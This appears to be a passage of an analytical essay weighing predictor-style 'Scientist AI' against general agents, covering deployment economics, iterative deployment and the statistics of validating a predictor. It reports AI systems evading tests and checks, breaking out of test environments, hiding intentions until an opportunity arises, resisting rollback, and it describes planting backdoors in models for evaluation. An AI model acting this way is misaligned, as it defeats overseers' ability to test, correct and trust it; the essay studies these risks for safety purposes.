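Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits how much speeding up the other steps can help. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each decision by a trading program, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Consider a loop of 200 steps, in which someone has to read the predictor's answer and set up the next experiment each time. A person who needs 30 minutes a step will spend 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. An agent that needs one minute will spend 3.3 hours. The experiments take time as well, and the total depends heavily on how much:

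| Length of each experiment | 200 steps with a person | 200 steps with an agent | Agent's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 100 hours | 3.3 hours | 30 times |
| 1 minute | 103 hours | 6.7 hours | 15.5 times |
| 1 hour | 300 hours | 203 hours | 1.5 times |
| 1 day | 4,900 hours | 4,803 hours | 1.02 times |

A program can often test a software change within a minute, so a company that requires a person at every step will fall far behind one that doesn't. But if a biologist has to grow cells for a day at each step, staying involved slows the work by only 2%. If the work ends in a four-year clinical trial, the 97 hours that the agent saves are less than 0.3% of the trial's length.

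The table describes one loop, but a company could run a thousand agents on a thousand loops. People would need 100,000 hours for that, or about 55 years of full-time work. Agents could therefore speed up even slow sciences by pursuing more ideas at once, as long as the laboratories had the capacity for the experiments.

People can also reduce their own share of the work. If the predictor proposes experiments in batches of 20 and a scientist spends two hours on each batch, all 200 experiments take 20 hours of the scientist's time instead of 100. But the result of one experiment can't influence the choice of others in the same batch.

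Gwern also doubts that the person adds much safety. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, people chose most of the moves at first. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Overseers who rarely find errors lose the skill to find them and eventually approve whatever they see.

That is a serious objection to relying on tired people as a safeguard, but it is weaker when the person's role is to say what they want. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, but a cancer patient may prefer a few good months to a longer and more painful treatment. Drexler makes a similar point about design work, where part of the job is finding out what people want.

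### Where agents would add most

Mathematics is close to the first row of the table. Trying out an idea takes almost no time, and a computer can check a finished proof, so an agent would keep nearly all of its speed advantage.

This favours Gwern's side, but it is little reason to build a general agent with wide powers. An agent that writes proofs needs a proof checker and computing time, but not a bank account or the right to install software on other people's machines.

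Writing code is only part of the work of producing software. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a company can then make only about 30% more releases if nothing else changes.

An advocate of general agents could answer that the company should hand over the other 64% as well. Some of it is probably routine testing and paperwork, which agents could do, but some is people deciding what to build and whether they like it, which a company can't hand over without losing control of its product. The proportions will vary by company. Researchers would need a predictor as capable as the agents to measure what agents add over tools, and none exists yet.

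### Advice that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky that showing people a plan is much less safe than it sounds. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every route. On harder problems, a program can search only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, and what it finds depends on how it searches. Somebody has to understand that search to make the tool safe, and Yudkowsky thought this would take nearly the same skills as making an agent safe.

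The tool also has to explain its answer. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure a cancer, no biologist can confirm just by thinking that the protein will fold as predicted. The problem is worse if the tool chooses explanations for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

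Bengio's design deals with the last example fairly well, since training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. Drexler similarly suggests that developers of systems that give advice can score a plan by its likely results if someone follows it, and give no credit for persuading anyone to do so. The user then sees several options with their drawbacks, benefits and risks. But he warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is attractive.

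Some predictions come true because people read them, even if nobody designed them to. Suppose a published forecast of a 90% chance that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money, while a forecast of 5% reassures them. The predictor could then give either forecast, and either might be accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability assuming that nobody will see the answer.

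That leaves only one correct answer, but it describes what would happen if the forecast stayed secret, and in reality the bank's customers see it. Also, if the data make it nearly certain that people will read the forecast, the assumption of secrecy has a probability close to zero, and the data then place almost no limit on the answer. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the predictor judge whether publishing the first copy's answer could do harm.

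A laboratory can make the protein and test it before any patient receives it, which makes that example less troubling. Nobody can run such a test on a ten-year economic strategy. Tools can therefore replace agents most safely where people can easily test the advice. In this respect, advice about how a new kind of agent will behave over several years is much more like the economic strategy than the protein.

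### The short step from tool to agent

Karnofsky's two instructions also show how easily someone could undo the restriction. A programmer could change "show the user the best action" to "carry out the best action". Turning a predictor into an agent takes slightly more code, because the program must repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to succeed and then carry out that action. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to build such a loop, with safeguards, but people who want no general agents at all need a different answer to how easily the restriction can be undone.

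Some of the safeguards against turning a predictor into an agent are technical. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe keeps no memory between questions and gives identical questions identical answers, so it can't slowly accumulate a long-term plan unless someone feeds its past answers back into it. This helps prevent accidental conversion, but a determined user can write a program that feeds the answers back. To prevent deliberate conversion, Bengio and colleagues rely on guardrails, security and law. Karnofsky similarly concluded that a programmer reckless enough to release an unsafe agent to gain power would also ignore any theory of safe agents, so other people have to stop them.

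Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models, because anyone who can modify a model can usually remove its safety measures. Drexler expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented it, and the AI services he described would make such agents easier to build. A world without general agents would therefore need permanent enforcement, even if everyone agreed that tools were good enough for most purposes.

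The tool itself might recommend being turned into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best plan has to consider all the resources its owner has, and the AI is one of them. If the payment company asks for the cheapest way to keep its service running at night, the best answer may be to connect the predictor to the servers and let it install repairs. The tool can recommend this without deceiving anyone, and the advice may be sound on cost. The company can refuse it, but will be under pressure from competitors that accept it.

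Another worry is that training may produce agents whether or not developers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. It argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. This is a good reason not to treat today's chatbots as tools merely because a company calls them that. It applies less clearly to Scientist AI, which would be trained differently.

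### Defence against rogue agents

People who don't want general agents might still need one for defence if somebody else built a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues make this argument, which is probably the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on agents being profitable or convenient.

Drexler's answer depends on defenders preparing early. He expected highly capable AI services to exist before general agents did. Governments could use these services to design defences, with some attacking each proposal and others repairing it, and then install the best ones. A hostile agent that appeared later would face opponents with more computing power, better intelligence and more equipment. So far, however, companies have put general agents into wide use without any such defences in place.

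Drexler accepts AI control for tactical decisions that people are too slow to make, such as when to fire a defensive missile. For strategy, he thinks people usually have time to choose between options that an AI suggests. American officials, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for a very fast response. The payment company could likewise decide in advance that a program may disconnect any machine that starts to copy the customer database. The program would be a very narrow agent, able to take only that one action.

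Aguirre would rather leave attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit. He proposes a large government programme to rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove it secure, to build controls into computer chips, and to prove properties of AI systems, such as a working off-switch. These proofs would protect against both human and AI attackers, but they would cover only the kinds of failure engineers thought to specify.

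None of this would stop an agent that changed its methods faster than people could write new rules, for example by switching from software flaws to faked phone calls and then to bribery. Drexler thinks events that call for such a rapid, unplanned response are unlikely, but one might be enough. However, a general agent able to counter all these methods would need very wide access to networks and money, and a mistake in its goals could do as much damage as the attack. Defence is therefore a better reason to research safe agents, and perhaps keep a tested design ready, than to deploy one before an attack.

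### What would be left for a general agent

Many of the usual examples of demand for agents involve narrow agents. Gwern points out that people who use Google Maps want to reach their destination, not to have good directions. A self-driving car can take them there without being able to trade shares or write software. His other examples include a stock-trading program and a military drone, each of which also does one kind of job. These examples show that people want machines to act for them, which Drexler already allows for, as do Bengio and colleagues.

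Keeping agents narrow is harder in practice. It's cheaper for a company to adapt one general model to many jobs than to train a separate model for each, so a coding assistant may be able to do far more than write code. Bengio and colleagues suggest smaller specialised models, which would help if customers accepted them. Several narrow agents could also work together against their users' interests. Drexler also worried that a large set of connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

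The clearest need for a general agent is in emergencies that are new, involve many fields and develop within minutes. Very large projects are a less certain case. If a thousand research loops in different sciences kept producing results relevant to one another, no group of people could read them all, and a general agent might make connections that people would miss. A predictor could find many of the same connections, but people would still have to decide which ones to follow up, which would delay work on good ideas.

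Individual owners would also want general agents. Someone who tells a general agent to make as much money as it legally can doesn't have to think of a business or supervise one, whereas a collection of services still needs somebody to choose what to sell. Drexler mentions money-making agents with open-ended goals as a particularly difficult problem. Society could do without them more easily than it could do without new medicines, but their owners would have a strong financial reason to disagree.

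## The case against waiting for a predictor

Developers have a financial reason to build agents now, but they also argue that this is safer than waiting, because a company learns to make agents safe by releasing them gradually and fixing what goes wrong. Critics of the Scientist AI plan add that the predictor may never be built, or may turn out to be an agent itself.

The dispute is mostly about whether developers should keep making agents more capable and giving them more power before anyone has a trustworthy predictor. Bengio doesn't ask companies to stop all work on agents in the meantime.

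### Failures that appear only in use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, contrasts two views of progress. In one, AI jumps from toy problems to changing the world, so developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially withheld for fear of misuse. In the other, each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now takes this second view and calls the resulting policy iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

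The policy draws on experience. OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020. About two years later, it wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. People often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most.

Part of the reason is that customers run many more tasks than a test does. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing the fault at least once. Customers who run 100,000 tasks will see it about ten times.

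Longer tests would help with that, but tests also differ from real use in ways that developers don't foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and gives an example. The company allowed limited internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained the new model to do better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task, because actions that each looked acceptable could together lead to a result nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad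 actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing agents to the public, since OpenAI learned all of this from limited use inside the company. The failures were also fairly easy to see. In one case, the model described how it was evading a check in its comments and written reasoning. An agent that hid its intentions might behave well throughout a limited release, and people could not learn from a later failure if it killed them.

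The policy also depends on progress being gradual. The blogger thezvi calls this assumption far too strong in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thinks AI has already gone through several abrupt changes, and that many present trends in AI behaviour would reverse, perhaps suddenly, once AI is capable enough. Lessons from this year's agents might then be wrong for next year's.

Developers can deploy iteratively without releasing every model. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of one advanced model over safety concerns and introduced "always-on" agents a day later, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

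The argument should also concern people who want a predictor first, because a predictor can only recognise hazards that its data reveal. If nobody runs capable agents, there will be few records of what such agents do. Developers could collect some in sealed test environments, but OpenAI's experience suggests that those records would miss some of the most important failures.

### What delay costs

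Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

These benefits count against waiting only if agents would provide them and tools would not. A rough calculation shows how much extinction risk they could justify. About 60 million people die each year, out of more than 8 billion. If advanced agents would prevent all of these deaths from the day they arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of everyone alive. Even for someone who cares only about people living now, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance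 of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If agents would prevent 1% of all deaths beyond those that tools could prevent, a ten-year delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.075 points.

The cures lost to delay are therefore a fairly weak reason on their own to accept a serious risk of extinction. They are a much better reason to object to a delay that doesn't lower the risk, for instance because it produces no better method.

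In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised another drawback of waiting. He would accept more risk from AI than Bengio would, perhaps 1%, because AI could also reduce other risks. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and only agents could remove them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. That is a large increase by the standards of the calculation above, but it holds only if agents are very good at preventing disasters and don't cause new ones.

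### A wait with no known end

Nobody can say how long developers would have to wait. Bengio says the work won't take a decade, because the design is close to that of present systems and can use the same tools. But LawZero (2026) said in July that a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA would help with "training and evaluating core components". Saine, who works at LawZero, told The Logic that a totally new model would come "maybe at the end".

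Training a large predictor would not end the wait either. The accuracy results that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. They don't establish how much of either is enough. Developers would still have to find out by experiment how close their predictor had come to the correct probabilities.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the plan "not doable", arguing mainly that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing. Suppose the payment company's records show more outages on nights when engineers install changes. The changes may cause the outages, engineers may install changes because an outage has begun, or heavy traffic may lead to both. All three explanations could produce the same records. To tell them apart, somebody has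 to intervene, for example by tossing a coin each night to decide whether to install anything. The essay concludes that an AI that can't act will never understand the world properly and will always lag behind those that can.

However, the company's engineers can toss the coin and record the results for the predictor to learn from, and scientists have published many such experiments. A reader of the essay added that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say what caused something. Another reply was that an AI relying on such knowledge would be indexing what people know, not doing science. That would be true if nobody ran new experiments, but Bengio's research cycle includes them. The claim that the predictor would fall behind is more plausible, for the reasons Gwern gives.

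The essay also doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality, but this objection no longer applies because the 2026 design states its hypotheses in ordinary language. A more serious objection is that training on human text would again produce an AI that plays characters, some of them malicious. Bengio proposes to prevent this by separating claims from facts in the data, but most of the certain facts come from mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements. On politics or psychology, the data contain almost only claims. The predictor would have to extend the distinction to those subjects, and Bengio and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test whether it does.

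Wiblin said he could imagine this going well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expects a failure to show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. But if all of a guardrail's predictions were that uncertain, it would block nearly everything, and the payment company would soon switch it off.

On LessWrong, where Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their 2025 paper, one reader pointed out that a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach a given ability, such as curing cancer. If more computing power also tends to produce more agency, the method would lose some of its safety benefit. The reader thought it might take experiments to find out how large this effect is.

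The plan may still be possible, but these objections make it hard to persuade companies to wait. A company might accept a two-year delay but is unlikely to accept one of unknown length.

### No clean moment of transition

A rule against moving to agents too early also requires that people can tell when the move happens. In the same discussion, one reader argued that if you act on the system's advice in any way, it is already an agent. Another thought that people can choose to turn an oracle into an agent but may not find it easy to choose not to. A predictor that forecasts what agents do over long periods will also learn how agents achieve their goals, and that knowledge will be available to any program that queries it.

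A defender of the plan replied that acting on the system's advice doesn't change how it chooses its answers. The defender saw agency as a spectrum, from a system trained for years on a company's share price to one scored in training only on its answers. But the defender conceded that a feedback loop built around an oracle could, in principle, produce dangerous agency.

Even the guardrail is borderline agentic. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that blocking an answer is an agentic choice with a single goal, avoiding danger, and that "we are already entering the agentic world once we install the guardrail".

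The payment company could go the rest of the way from a predictor to an agent without anyone noticing or deciding to build one. In January its engineers ask the predictor to rate their changes. In March a program starts sorting the changes by rating. In May the program starts installing the safest ones at night. In August it also starts writing changes, by asking the predictor what a good engineer would write, and at that point the company has an agent.

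Somebody could still have asked for evidence at the first handoff in May, when the program gained the power to install changes based on a verdict, or at another in August. Managers can see changes in permissions even if they can't say when a program becomes an agent. The lack of a clean transition is a good argument against a single date on which the wait ends, but developers still need to check each increase in power. A uniform standard for these checks would seem odd, because few people would delay the night-time repairs in May until the predictor had met the standard for approving a superintelligent agent.

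### Wiblin's expected-value argument

Even someone who expects a predictor to be safer may think it deserves only a small share of the effort. Wiblin put this argument to Bengio as the reasoning of many people who work on AI safety. Suppose present practices carry a 50% chance of disaster, and fixing the worst faults in current systems would reduce that to 10%. A much better method could then reduce it to zero. The fixes would cut the risk by 40 percentage points and the better method by only 10 more, so the better method is a quarter as valuable. Wiblin called a 10% risk preposterous, but on these figures most of the effort should go to fixing current systems.

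Bengio replied that on a logarithmic scale, going to zero is infinitely better. Wiblin answered that he was talking about expected value, and for a single gamble he is right. Ratios become more important if the gamble repeats. Suppose each generation of AI systems carries the same independent risk r, so that the chance of surviving n generations is (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Generations | Survival at 50% risk each | Survival at 10% risk each | Gain from 50% to 10% | Gain from 10% to zero |
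|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 56 points | 41 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 35 points | 65 points |

From the seventh generation on, removing the last 10% is worth more than all the patching. But the risks may not be independent. If the 10% mostly reflects doubt about whether patching works at all, surviving the first few generations would be evidence that it does, and the later risks would be smaller. Bengio instead expects patching to become harder, comparing it to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse is growing.

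His main reply was that the approaches are not mutually exclusive, and that developing the alternative would cost a fraction of what companies now spend. This is a good answer because Wiblin's 40 and 10 points are totals, and a funder needs to know how much risk additional money would remove. Suppose another $200 million spent on patching would lower the risk by 0.1 points, because many people already work on the obvious faults. Suppose the same amount spent on a predictor would raise the chance of getting a working one by 2 percentage points. If a working predictor would remove the last 10 points of risk, that spending would lower the expected risk by 0.2 points, twice as much as patching. If it raised the chance by only half a point, patching would be the better use of the money.

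The fraction is small for now. Wiblin put the companies' combined spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while Canada and Germany have promised at most US$216 million, about 0.1% of $200 billion. Using the predictor could cost much more than developing it. Wiblin estimated that a company would need about twice as much computing to build an equally capable predictor alongside its agent, which Bengio called "roughly right".

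Bengio's remaining reply is that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. This rejects Wiblin's use of expected value, which counts every percentage point of risk that patching removes as a benefit. Under a 1% limit, a method that only lowers the risk to 10% isn't good enough, however high the risk was before. But a limit may rule out every option. If other companies' agents carry a risk above 1% whatever a careful company does, then waiting exceeds the limit too, and the company still has to compare risks. Wiblin's position is somewhere in between. His best guess is that patching will probably be enough to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but he wants the odds of that to be 90% or 99%.

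The 10% is probably the most important assumption. If patching stalls at 30%, a better method could be worth up to 30 points. The zero is too optimistic, since an honest predictor can still make mistakes and people can still misuse it. If the predictor left 6 of the last 10 points in place, it would be worth only 4.

None of these figures shows whether to wait. Wiblin and Bengio were discussing how to divide the effort. Even if governments gave LawZero all the money it asks for, companies could keep releasing more powerful agents every month.

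### Four questions that divide the positions

How long people must wait after training a predictor depends on what record would be enough to trust its verdicts. If a few years of accurate forecasts about software changes would do, the wait could be fairly short. If only forecasts about whole new kinds of agent count, the predictor can't build up a record until people have built some of those agents, so a strict rule of waiting would prevent the record it requires.

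Iterative deployment assumes that developers can extend trust in steps, and Bengio and colleagues also hope for strong assurance at each step. But a patient dishonest agent would pass every early step, and the developers would become more confident each time.

A move to trusted agents may be hard to reverse. OpenAI's policy relies on being able to pause a model or roll it back, which worked when only a limited group inside the company was using the model. It would be much harder if hospitals and banks depended on the agents, or if an agent resisted.

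Developers often say that if they wait, a less careful competitor will go first. If so, one company's restraint may achieve very little, and the case for waiting depends on whether governments can make the others wait too.

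## What record would justify trusting its verdicts

Before a handoff, developers would want to see the predictor's validation record, which pairs its past verdicts with outcomes that somebody has confirmed without relying on the predictor. A verdict is a probability that an action or agent will cause a specified harm, so a single outcome rarely shows that it was wrong. If the predictor gives a software change a 3% chance of causing an outage and the outage happens, the estimate may still have been right. Developers therefore have to score many verdicts together.

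### How to score a predictor

Suppose the payment company installs 100 software changes, 10 of which cause an outage, and three predictors rated all of them in advance.

| Predictor | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for every change | 0.090 |
| B | 40% for 20 changes, of which 8 caused outages; 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 did | 0.068 |
| C | 60% for the 10 changes that caused outages; 50% for the other 90 | 0.241 |

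The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there was an outage and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. Predictor A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help engineers choose between changes. Predictor C perfectly separates harmful changes from harmless ones, an ability called discrimination, but its probabilities for the harmless ones are far too high. Predictor B is calibrated, discriminates fairly well and gets the best score.

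The engineers could still use C once they noticed that every change it rates at 60% fails and every change it rates at 50% works. Forecasters often make such corrections. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that fitting a correction to past forecasts improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But a correction works only if new questions resemble the old ones.

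The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the chance of an outage is p and the predictor reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. Averaging the differences without squaring them would not have this property. For a change with a 10% risk, an honest report of 10% would then have an expected score of 0.18, while a false report of 0% would have a better one, 0.10.

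For rare harms, the Brier score barely separates a good predictor from one that dangerously understates the risk. If a change has a 1-in-10,000 chance of wiping the customer database, a predictor that reports zero worsens its expected score by only 0.00000001. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for reporting zero, but only after the database has been wiped.

### Why rare disasters defeat counting

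The company could instead count how often a change that the predictor rated safe went on to cause serious harm. Suppose this happens with probability p each time, independently. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean trials, which would take just over four years at 20 changes a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

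The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The trials also have to be independent and similar to future use. If the 30,000 changes were 300 batches of 100 near-copies that work or fail together, the company would have only 300 independent trials and could claim a rate below 1%, not below 0.01%.

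Engineers have faced this problem with aircraft control software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that such software have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would only shorten the wait to 114 years.

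A predictor could give thousands of verdicts in an hour, but each one adds to its record only once somebody learns whether it was true. Finding out takes at most a day for a verdict on a software change but may take years for one on the conduct of a new agent.

Retraining also makes it harder to build a long enough record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time. A developer that retrained its predictor every few months would never collect four years of trials on one version. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have developed ways to use evidence from before a change, but these assume the change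 was an improvement.

### Would two predictors be enough?

The company could test with fewer known dangers by using two predictors and multiplying their miss rates, but this is valid only if their misses are independent. In that case, two predictors that each miss one danger in 1,000 will both miss the same danger only once in a million, and the company could establish each miss rate with about 3,000 known dangers.

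Butler and Finelli show why it is risky to assume that failures are independent. In their example, several versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The true rate might be 10⁻⁷, and a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. Engineers would take this as support for independence and publish a failure rate a thousand times too low.

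Experiments suggest that joint failures are common. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini note, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Two predictors trained on the same data by similar methods would probably share even more of their errors.

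### What prior confidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and then sees it run for some time without failure, should give it even odds of running that long again without failure. By this calculation, an agent that has worked safely for two years would have a 50% chance of two more safe years and a 20% chance of eight more.

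A similar formula applies to methods. If a method of building systems has succeeded in all n cases so far, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a predictor has approved five new kinds of agent and all five turned out well, the chance that the sixth does too is 6/7, or about 86%. To reach 99.99%, the predictor would need 9,998 successes in a row, and nobody is going to build that many new kinds of agent.

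Before testing, developers would already know how the predictor was trained and what the mathematics implies about it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without overstating it. The assessor makes only a limited claim, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure. Many sets of prior beliefs fit that claim, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test.

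Suppose the company wants 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and begins with some confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The least favourable beliefs put that share of confidence at exactly 1 in 100,000 and all the rest just above 1 in 10,000. The number of clean trials needed then depends heavily on where the company starts:

| Initial confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
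|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes optimistically that high initial confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount. The danger, as the last row shows, is that a confident enough assessor can skip the test altogether. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis, and complain that people have often made strong claims for software methods with little evidence.

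The theorem of Bengio and colleagues might supply some of this confidence, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes, which would also count as failures here. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product itself. If the training code contains an error, even a correct theorem might not apply to the trained predictor.

### Screening agent designs

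Even a fairly accurate predictor can approve a worrying number of dangerous agents if enough of the submitted designs are dangerous. Suppose developers submit 1,000 designs, of which 5% are dangerous, and the predictor misses 10% of the dangerous designs and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. It then approves 5 of the 50 dangerous designs and about 902 of the 950 safe ones. About 0.55% of the approved designs are therefore dangerous, roughly one-ninth of the rate among submitted designs.

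The same predictor gives very different results if the share of dangerous designs changes:

| Dangerous designs among those submitted | Dangerous designs among those approved | Safe designs among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 85% |
| 5% | 0.55% | 51% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 49% | 0.6% |

Nobody knows which row applies to superintelligent agents. Someone who thinks most ways of building one lead to disaster should look at the bottom of the table, where this predictor's approval is about as reliable as a coin toss. An optimist would look at the top, where most rejections are false alarms and developers would be tempted to ignore them. They could agree completely on the predictor's record and still disagree on whether to build an agent it had approved.

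If 5% of designs are dangerous, the predictor can miss at most 0.18% of the dangerous ones to keep them below 1 in 10,000 approved designs. To show that its miss rate is this low by the 3/n rule, developers would have to test it on nearly 1,700 designs they knew to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. Correct verdicts on safe designs would not help show this, however many there were.

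Developers may also eventually get a dangerous design approved by making small changes and resubmitting it each time the predictor rejects it. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of the first seven will more likely than not pass. A miss rate measured on fresh designs would then greatly understate the chance of approving a dangerous design, so people need to record rejected attempts as well as the final verdict.

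### The missing answers

All these calculations assume that somebody can find out which designs were dangerous. For software changes, the company can wait a day and look. But the only full test of whether an agent is safe is to run it in the real world for as long as anyone means to use it. If the agent is unsafe, the test may cause the harm that the verdict was supposed to prevent.

The record would also leave out some of the predictor's errors. Nobody would run the designs it rejected, so its false alarms would go undetected. A wrongly approved agent would count as a miss only if it did visible harm. If the agent was waiting for a better opportunity to do harm, the record would count the "safe" verdict as correct, making the predictor look more accurate than it was.

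Researchers therefore need substitutes, and one is to train models with known hidden flaws. They could take several hundred small models, train some to write a back door into software whenever a certain phrase appears, and ask the predictor which ones have the flaw. They would know the right answers because they planted the flaw themselves. This is probably the only practical way to collect the 1,700 dangerous cases.

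Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. A predictor might learn to recognise the traces of a particular planting method and still miss natural flaws. Researchers could test for this by having separate teams plant flaws using methods that don't appear in the predictor's data. If it caught 99% of the familiar kind and 60% of the new kind, the 60% would be a better guide to how well it finds natural flaws. Some of the supposedly clean models may also have flaws that nobody planted, and if the predictor reported them, its correct answers would be scored as errors.

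Another substitute is to have the predictor forecast the results of experiments before they are revealed. A laboratory might train an agent by a new method, measure how often it cheats on programming tasks, and keep the figure secret until the predictor has answered, so the predictor can't have seen it in its training data. Epoch AI gives the same reason for trusting ForecastBench, a forecasting test that uses only questions whose outcomes are still unknown. These experiments would also test the predictor on real agents with flaws that arose naturally. But they would mostly measure behaviour over hours or weeks, and an agent that recognised it was in a laboratory might behave well there.

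Developers can also test a predictor on past cases withheld from its training. They might train it on data up to the end of 2025 and ask which of the agents released in 2026 would break into outside systems. They can score the answers immediately because the outcomes are known, but keeping those outcomes hidden is hard. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how web searches and wrongly dated articles leak outcomes to the predictor. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, and the review cites a 52% gap in Brier scores when models have to pretend not to know an outcome.

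A clean test on past cases therefore needs a predictor trained only on older data, which would be expensive at full scale. The case descriptions would also need care, because someone who writes up an agent after it has caused an incident will naturally mention the permissions that turned out to matter, and leave them out for an agent that caused no incident.

### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

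AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

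The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and it uses statistics to compare those forecasts with the AI systems' answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the AI systems with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

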